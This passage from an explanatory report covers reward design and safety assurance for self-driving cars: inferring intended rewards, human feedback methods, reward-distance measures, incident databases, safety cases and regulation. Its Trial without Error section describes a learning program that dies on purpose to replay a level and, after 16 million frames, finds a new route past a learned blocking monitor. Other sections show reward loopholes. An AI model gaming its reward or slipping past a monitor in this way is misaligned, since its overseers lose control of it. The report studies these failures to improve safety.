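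If grass is truly −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, and the designer has a 95% chance of writing a reward that leads to the dirt route. If grass is truly −1, the dirt route is still worth −6 but the grass route is worth −4, and that chance is 27%. Her reward does lead to the dirt route, so the probability that she meant −3 rises from 50% to 78%.

Neither route crosses lava, so lava's weight does not affect any of these figures. True weights of −20, 0 and +20 explain her choice equally well, so each stays as likely as it was before. This would hold even if she had written a number for lava, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in training.

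On a new map, the robot can either cross three squares of dirt and one of lava or go around the lava over six squares of dirt.

| True weight of lava | Across the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −23 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| +20 | +17 | −6 |
| Average | −3 | −6 |
| Worst case | −23 | −6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a reward of 0 and crosses it. It also crosses if it maximizes the average reward over what the designer might have meant, because averaging discards the uncertainty about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

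### Tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A simulated designer supplied the reward, and they counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The designer's reward could have relied on either sensor, and the training maps could not settle which, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava signal, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, the cautious robot still mostly avoided lava. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could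 label lava as the target.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot compares every outcome with staying where it is, it will stay put whenever it is unsure, which is harmless on a grid but not for a car in a traffic lane. The researchers compared several reference points and used the one that worked best, the average behaviour in training. They think it worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, so it may not work as well on maps unlike the training maps, where caution matters most.

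### What the inference takes for granted

Even in the example, the cautious robot would miss 23 points by going around the lava if lava were worth +20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. A car that avoided every unfamiliar road marking would be of little use.

The method also needs an accurate record of what the designer considered. Suppose the record wrongly included a map with a lava shortcut. Her reward would send the robot across the lava, and the program would count this as evidence that she didn't mind lava.

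The model of her mistakes may be wrong too. Raising *β* from 0.5 to 2 in the example raises the confidence that grass is −3 from 78% to 98%, with no new evidence. If she made a mistake about grass, trusting her more only increases the program's confidence in that mistake. The model assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are less likely. But many of the experts studied by Booth and colleagues made the same mistake, and the model does not account for shared habits.

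A more basic limit is that the method infers weights only for a fixed list of measurements, so it can't account for a concern that nobody measured.

Designers can produce the evidence more easily by writing a separate reward for each environment. In the user studies in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people did this, and a program combined their rewards by a similar inference. This took 25.7% less time than writing one reward for all the environments. It also reduced regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible score, by 43.6% on average.

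### Scenes where candidate rewards disagree

A program can also use its uncertainty about the intended reward to choose what to ask the designer. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that infers a range of rewards the designer might have meant, then searches simulated scenes for the one that should narrow that range most. The designer revises the reward for that scene, and the process repeats.

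In the delivery van example, the car waits whether the collision penalty is 20,000 or 100,000, so a designer who writes 20,000 might have meant 100,000. A more dangerous street would not show which she meant, because the car would wait there with either penalty. On a quieter street, where passing has a one-in-5,000 chance of a collision, waiting scores −10, while passing scores −5 with the lower penalty and −21 with the higher one. The car passes with the lower penalty and waits with the higher one, so the designer's reaction shows which penalty she meant.

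He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. Fourteen robotics experts produced 36 reward designs over four rounds. The program chose some of the scenes, and the others were random or the most crowded available. Rewards designed with the program's scenes had the fewest violations in new scenes, as measured by seven tests for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. One scene that exposed a crash had only two other cars on a nearly empty road. In other scenes, the car narrowly missed something without failing any of the seven tests, so a search for test failures would not have found them.

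The study was small, and all the experts worked at the researchers' institution. The method also assumes that the simulator can generate the scenes that matter, so it would never show the designer lava unless somebody had put lava in the simulator.

### Feedback on imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a program that does not need a written reward. It uses a model of how the world responds to actions to generate short sequences of hypothetical behaviour. A person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.

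ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence: those on which the networks disagree, those unlike anything labelled so far, those with the highest predicted reward, and those with the lowest. The high-reward sequences can expose a loophole before a policy exploits it, and the low-reward ones test whether the networks can identify danger.

One task was to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. Early on, the networks gave their highest scores to a corner beyond the goal, and labelling that corner "neutral" corrected them. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered the trap in the final test. Two comparison programs, which could request labels only for places they had visited, learned of no unsafe positions and failed 75% of the time.

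The test favoured ReQueST, because the programs started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. When they started in the same place in both, the comparison programs did as well as ReQueST or better. The labels came from a simulated user with access to the true reward. In a racing game, sequences invented with too much freedom were incomprehensible.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off its edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so the program could learn to predict what it would see. Contractors spent another ten hours scoring video clips generated by the program, drawing a curve for each clip to show how good each moment was.

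The program trained with ReQueST collected two of the three apples on average. A standard learning program collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of which were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The standard program lost only one point for a fall, because penalties of five or ten kept it from learning the task. Strict collision penalties can similarly keep a car from learning to drive.

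The contractors' curves also had a loophole. They rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. The researchers noticed this and manually added a bonus for eating the apple.

Rahtz and colleagues also point out that the method works best when danger is visible before it becomes harm. People can show a program what the edge of a cliff looks like without falling, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Few people could supply the safe examples for expert tasks such as helicopter aerobatics.

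### A person who blocks mistakes

Another way to learn without accidents is to let the program act but have a person stop each dangerous action. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, replaced any action that would cause a "catastrophe" and penalized the program. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The network did the same job as a computed shield, but because it had learned from examples, there was no proof that it would stop every dangerous action.

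In two games with simple catastrophes, such as moving a paddle into a forbidden zone, the programs learned to play well without causing any. In the third, *Road Runner*, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, and blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the blocking network failed in *Road Runner*. Dying at the right moment let the program repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another, which was to move to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the coyote. The network presumably failed to recognise the danger because the scene looked unlike its training examples. Twenty minutes spent correcting mislabelled examples cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A monitor that has worked for millions of steps can therefore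 still fail when an optimiser can earn more reward by getting past it.

Saunders and colleagues also calculated the labour:

time = seconds per frame × frames per dangerous frame × dangerous frames needed.

In the game with the paddle, collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one example every 166 frames. But a program that already avoids the forbidden zone tries to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days.

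The problem would be far worse for cars. At the human rate of one reported crash per half a million miles, a car would have to drive 60 million miles to give its supervisor 120 crashes to prevent. Staged hazards would reduce that distance, but somebody would have to think of them. The supervisor must also react in time, which Saunders and colleagues say rules out inherently fast tasks.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, robots that learn from human corrections still generally need a person to watch them, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's method gives these jobs to a second learning program and keeps a person as a backup. This saves labour, but the person must then watch automation that rarely fails, as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

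### Comparing rewards without training

All these methods produce a reward or a range of rewards, and engineers need to know how close it is to the right one. The usual test is to train a policy on the reward and watch how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) argues that this test can't distinguish a bad reward from a failed optimiser, and that it covers only one environment. The paper's measure, EPIC, compares two rewards without training a policy.

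It first removes anything that a potential-based bonus could have added, since such bonuses don't change the best policy. For each step from *s* to *s′*, it replaces the reward with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + average of [*γR*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − *γR*(*S*, *A*, *S′*)],

where capital letters stand for randomly chosen states and actions. If a bonus raises the reward for reaching *s′*, it lowers the reward for leaving *s′* to match, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − *ρ*)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

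Gleave and colleagues tested it on a maze whose true reward they knew. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on two samples of steps, and then the true score of policies trained on that reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, random and expert movement | Score in the maze | Score with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
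| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance went with a good score, even after the researchers moved the wall. The researchers designed a fourth reward, Mirage, to defeat the distance measure. Mirage equals the true reward except at one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reached that spot, so Mirage looked like the best of the four but produced the worst policy. A fault in a driving reward that matters only in rare situations could go undetected in the same way.

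Sampling more crashes would not solve the problem. In the delivery van example, the two collision penalties are 1,000 and 20,000. If one sampled step in 1,000 is a collision, these penalties are so much larger than the other reward terms that the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and their EPIC distance is below 0.01. The car still passes the van under one reward and waits under the other.

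*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures that avoids this. One version scores each action by how much better or worse it is, on average, than following some fixed policy, then rescales the scores to a standard size. If the fixed policy is to wait, passing the van is 8 points better with the lower penalty and 11 points worse with the higher one. After rescaling, these become +1 and −1, so the two rewards are as far apart as possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret and that a large distance implies a large one.

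Unlike EPIC, the calculation needs the environment's transition probabilities, including the one-in-1,000 chance of a collision. If engineers have that number wrong, the distance will be wrong too. Another difficulty is that logged data contains only a few of the possible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses that problem.

### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

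Both measures need a second reward for comparison, and the true reward is known only in benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods use the same data, since the same gaps in the data may affect them all.

The measure in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses people's rankings in place of a true reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies it both to tuning rewards by hand and to learning them, and gives the formula

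(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)).

*P* is the number of pairs of outcomes ranked the same way by the person and under the reward, and *Q* is the number ranked in opposite ways. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

The outcomes of arriving, staying parked and crashing halfway can be compared in three pairs. Most people would rank them in that order, but the reward published with the CARLA simulator ranks crashing halfway above staying parked. It gets two pairs right and one wrong, so it scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If the designers add 97 easy pairs that the reward gets right, its score rises to 0.98, although it still ranks the crash above staying parked. Each pair on which the reward and the person disagree is therefore worth examining, whatever the score.

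When several people supply the rankings, even a good reward may have a coefficient well below 1. In the survey by Helou and colleagues, the typical participant agreed with the crowd on 84.1% of pairs, which would give a coefficient of about 0.68 if there were no ties.

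## Crash reports, safety cases and the legal standard

Designers can check a reward function against people's rankings only for outcomes that somebody thought to include. Studying accidents at other organisations reveals outcomes that nobody thought of, without putting anyone at further risk, and partly replaces staging failures. But an accident report doesn't settle how much risk of a similar accident is acceptable. Depending on the country, that decision falls mainly to the company or to the government.

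### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers systems in use, whereas Krakovna's list of gamed objectives comes mostly from games and simulators. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. McGregor built the database with the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and non-profit groups, and modelled it partly on aviation's accident records.

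*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines an incident as a case in which an AI system is implicated in causing harm or nearly causing it. A later event with similar causes, harms and technology counts as a variant of the earlier one. Aviation uses narrower terms, under which an accident involves death or substantial damage and an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident.

Anyone can submit a published report, and editors review it. All the reports on one event share an incident number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, had 18 reports in 2020. McGregor wanted several reports for each event because people often disagree about the cause, as they did about the roles of technology and human error in the Boeing crashes. He also let different groups add their own labels, for example by industry or type of unfairness, rather than use a single official classification.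 Users can search by any of these labels.

The database opened with more than 1,000 reports. By 2024 it had over 3,300 from 96 named submitters, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found 874 incidents in a copy downloaded on 13 January 2025.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that most of the material in both this database and its main counterpart, AIAAIC, comes from news and trade media. McGregor treats the number of reports on an incident as a rough measure of public interest, so that number is weak evidence of how often that kind of failure happens.

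### From a picture on a bus to a requirement

One of McGregor's examples is incident 36, in which a woman in China faced public shaming for jaywalking after an image-recognition system found her face in a picture on the side of a bus. McGregor concludes that the safety tests for a self-driving car with image recognition must include such pictures.

An engineer might turn this into a requirement that the car brake hard for a picture on a bus no more than once in 1,000 encounters. Using the same arithmetic as RAND's mileage figure, about 3,000 encounters without hard braking would support this with 95% confidence. A simulator can supply that many, if the car's software responds to simulated pictures much as it would to real ones.

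This requirement is dangerous on its own, because a car that ignored everybody standing beside a bus would meet it. The engineer also needs a test in which a real person steps out in front of the picture, with a limit on how often the car may fail to brake. Together, the two limits set the trade-off between needless braking and missed hazards that Uber's designers faced. The engineer has to choose both limits, since the database entry provides only the scene.

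### Crash reports to a regulator

NHTSA collects crash reports directly from companies under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They must also report crashes with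 less damage if their vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

A company may have to report a crash even if its automated car hit nothing, for example if the car's braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between two other vehicles. The penalty for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting order runs for three years from April 2025. In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years, according to the US Department of Transportation.

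However, the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts. When a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anything, the order did not require Waymo to report it, and NHTSA learned of the incident from the media.

American aviation has a separate channel for reporting near misses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report voluntarily, and NASA removes identifying details before it publishes anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

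| | AI Incident Database | NHTSA's order | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone with a published source | Companies named in the order | Pilots, controllers and other staff |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes | No |
| Near misses | If somebody has published an account | No | Yes |
| What the public can't see | Whatever the published reports omit | Personal details, and up to three fields at the company's request | Names and other identifying details |

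A pilot who reports a near miss can explain what she was trying to do and why it seemed right at the time. The equivalent for an automated car would be the scores its planner gave each option.

### What the records leave out

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The first has two crashes per million miles and the second has five, but the crash data would show only the totals of 40 and 10.

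Reporting is also uneven, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. Driverless cars usually transmit detailed records, so their operators learn of crashes quickly. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company with good data links can therefore appear more dangerous than one with poor links. NHTSA warns against treating the reports as statistically representative.

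The public files list details such as the vehicle, the type of road, the object hit and a narrative of the crash. They have no field for how the software scored its options. The narrative could include this, but companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for.

An investigator would learn more about the objective from a record of the car's decisions than from a record of its crashes. In the delivery van example, passing saves nine steps, so the car passes whenever it estimates the collision risk to be below 9/*C*, where *C* is the collision penalty. If a log shows that the car waited when it estimated a risk of one in 1,000 and passed when it estimated one in 5,000, the penalty must be between 9,000 and 45,000. The investigator could work this out without seeing the code and without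 anyone being hurt, provided the log included the car's risk estimates.

Evidence that incident databases prevent repeat failures is weak. McGregor credits aviation's shared records with part of its progress, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over that period, so the figure doesn't show how much the records contributed. For AI, he describes how engineers and managers could use the database, but does not measure whether those who used it avoided repeat failures. Measuring this would require counting how often each failure could have happened again, and these collections lack that exposure data. The school bus violations also continued after reports, videos and a recall, so knowing about a failure is not enough to prevent it from happening again.

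### Claims, arguments and evidence

An accident involving another developer's system is more useful when a developer has to explain why its own system would not do the same thing. The developer can put that explanation in a safety case, which starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe without a driver on the streets of central Phoenix". An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence such as test results, calculations or proofs.

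For the car behind the delivery van, part of the case might look like this.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The collision penalty makes the car wait whenever passing is too dangerous | The risk at which passing and waiting score the same, reviewed by people outside the design team |
| The trained policy chooses the option with the better score | Comparison with exact solutions of small problems |
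| The car's estimates of collision risk are accurate | Recorded traffic and track tests |

These claims correspond to the objective, the optimiser and the model of the world. If a developer proved only the last two, the safety case would show that the car reliably does what its objective rewards, which would mean passing every van if the penalty were 1,000.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Koopman led the drafting. Much of it lists topics and known pitfalls, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that would show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. It sets no acceptable level of risk, so each developer has to choose one and defend it.

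Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. Its main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It supports this with claims that they drive proficiently in normal conditions, fail safely, improve continuously and withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. A check of the objective would fit best under proficient driving. The outline includes little of the evidence for these claims, so outsiders can't tell whether Aurora audits the objective's weights.

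### Looking for reasons to disagree

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases on the grounds that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

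Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case" to change what its writers look for. Leveson argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. Other safety engineers recommend listing "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and keeping each one open until evidence resolves it.

Incident reports are a good source of defeaters. After the school bus recall, for example, any developer whose car makes way for ambulances could ask whether making way might outweigh a duty to stay stopped. The adaptive stress testing used on ACAS X can generate other defeaters, because it rewards a search program for finding failures. Neither method helps much if the team that chose the weights also decides when a defeater has been answered, which is a reason to take independent assessment seriously.

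The quality of the safety case also affects how many test miles a company needs. Zhao and colleagues calculate that assessors who start out more confident need fewer miles. A case built only from favourable evidence could make assessors confident without good reason.

### The British standard

In Great Britain, a minister decides whether a self-driving vehicle may use the roads. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the minister must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. These principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall.

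The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of a government letter in Beyond the Vote (2026).

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the minimum safety standard at that of careful and competent drivers. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a still higher standard, but the department found that nobody had defined one, and worried that it would delay vehicles that could save lives.

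Nobody had clearly defined "careful and competent" either. The department therefore lists ten principles of behaviour, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, driving predictably and interacting safely with emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete test for automated lane-keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

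The draft British principles have no order of priority. One calls for smooth and stable driving even in unexpected events, another calls for timely action to avoid or minimise harm, and the draft gives no rule for trading these aims against each other. Uber's designers had to make that trade-off when they set limits on hard braking.

Another principle, more specific than a weighted sum usually is, is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A car that halved injuries to passengers and doubled injuries to cyclists could reduce total injuries and still violate the principle. An audit of the objective would therefore have to examine each group separately.

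The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, a problem Kalra and Paddock quantified. Crash rates also vary from road to road, police records are incomplete, and crash figures arrive too late for a decision made before the vehicle is in use.

### The UN regulation

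On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use other approval systems, including the United States.

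The British consultation gave early 2027 as the expected date for Regulation 185 to take effect. The regulation does not automatically bind every country, because a member of the underlying agreement can object to it or decline to apply it from its starting date, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

Manufacturers must show that their systems are free from unreasonable risk and, as a general concept, at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need a safety case, a company-wide system for managing safety, sound test methods, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

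A month before the vote, Britain proposed guidance on the comparison with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes the proposal, under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard. Some might compare the car with a model of a reference driver, and others with a list of good behaviours. Two manufacturers could then meet the same requirement using different measures of safety, and an approval authority would have to judge whether both were adequate.

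The group also discussed whom a car must protect. In May, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the question until July. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a car might encounter. If the reward function is a weighted sum, the definition of a road user would affect whether hitting a dog has its own penalty or counts only as damage to the car.

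A safety case under these rules could include an audit of the reward function. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the parallel regulation as covering safety management, several kinds of testing, the safety case and monitoring, and lists no separate check of the objective. The British draft does not mention reward or cost functions either. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules but describes them as a beginning, not definitive proof that the technology is safe.

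### American law in late 2026

The United States has no equivalent federal approval for a car's driving behaviour. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that these standards mainly assume a human driver. NHTSA can investigate vehicles on the road and seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In practice, the manufacturer approves the risk its own objective allows, and NHTSA may object later.

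States can add conditions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026), California has separate permits for testing and commercial service, and New York requires a licensed person behind the wheel. Texas, Arizona and Florida allow tests without one.

In a national strategy published on 3 September 2026, the federal government promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The strategy is not legally binding. Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that NHTSA is still developing an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule.

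NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he says manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. That would be a more exact test than the British or UN standard, but nobody can judge how strict it is until NHTSA publishes the details. NHTSA is further along on equipment, having already proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles and, as Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports, changing the rules for lamps and turn signals.

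The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute on the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House subcommittee advanced it on 10 February 2026, but it had gone no further by mid-October. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a separate House bill with similar provisions for commercial trucks.

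The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act included a safety case requirement. Smart Cities Dive reported that at a House subcommittee hearing that month, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that developers would not routinely have to submit the case to the government. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) added that the draft would allow commercial service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. A safety case that stays in the company's files can still improve a design, but the regulator has no chance to question a reward weight before the car is in use.

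### From a legal standard to a collision weight

None of these standards specifies how much collision risk a car may accept to save time. The van example shows what a regulator would have to add. Suppose the risk of passing varies evenly from street to street, from zero to one in 1,000, and the car knows the risk on each street. With a penalty *C*, it passes on streets where the risk is below 9/*C*. If *r* is the average number of collisions per van encountered, then

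*r* = 1,000 × (9/*C*)² / 2, so *C* = √(40,500 / *r*).

| Collisions the regulator allows | Smallest penalty that complies | Vans the car passes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 vans | 20,100 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 vans | 63,600 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 vans | 201,000 | 4% |

If designers knew how risk varied between streets, a numerical limit would therefore give them a minimum penalty but no maximum. A car with a penalty of a billion would also comply, but it would almost never pass a van. To set the exact weight, somebody would also have to decide how much delay is worth avoiding, and a minimum safety standard gives little guidance on that.

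The "careful and competent" standard doesn't even specify the limit on acceptable risk. Two experts could agree that a careful driver sometimes passes a parked van but disagree by a factor of ten about how much risk is acceptable, which would change the minimum penalty by a factor of about three.

Tests of behaviour could narrow the range even without a legal limit on crashes. If examiners agreed that a careful driver would wait on one street and pass on another, the penalty would have to fit both judgements, as with the logged decisions. But examiners can't tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 5,000 by watching a street, so somebody would have to measure the risks and tell them.

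A more practical rule would require developers to state, in the safety case, the risk at which their car switches from waiting to passing. The regulator could then ask whether a careful driver would accept that risk, without choosing the weight. Knox and colleagues' third check already shows how to calculate the risk for simple rewards. For a learned policy whose scores nobody can read directly, the developer would have to estimate it from the car's choices across many simulated streets.
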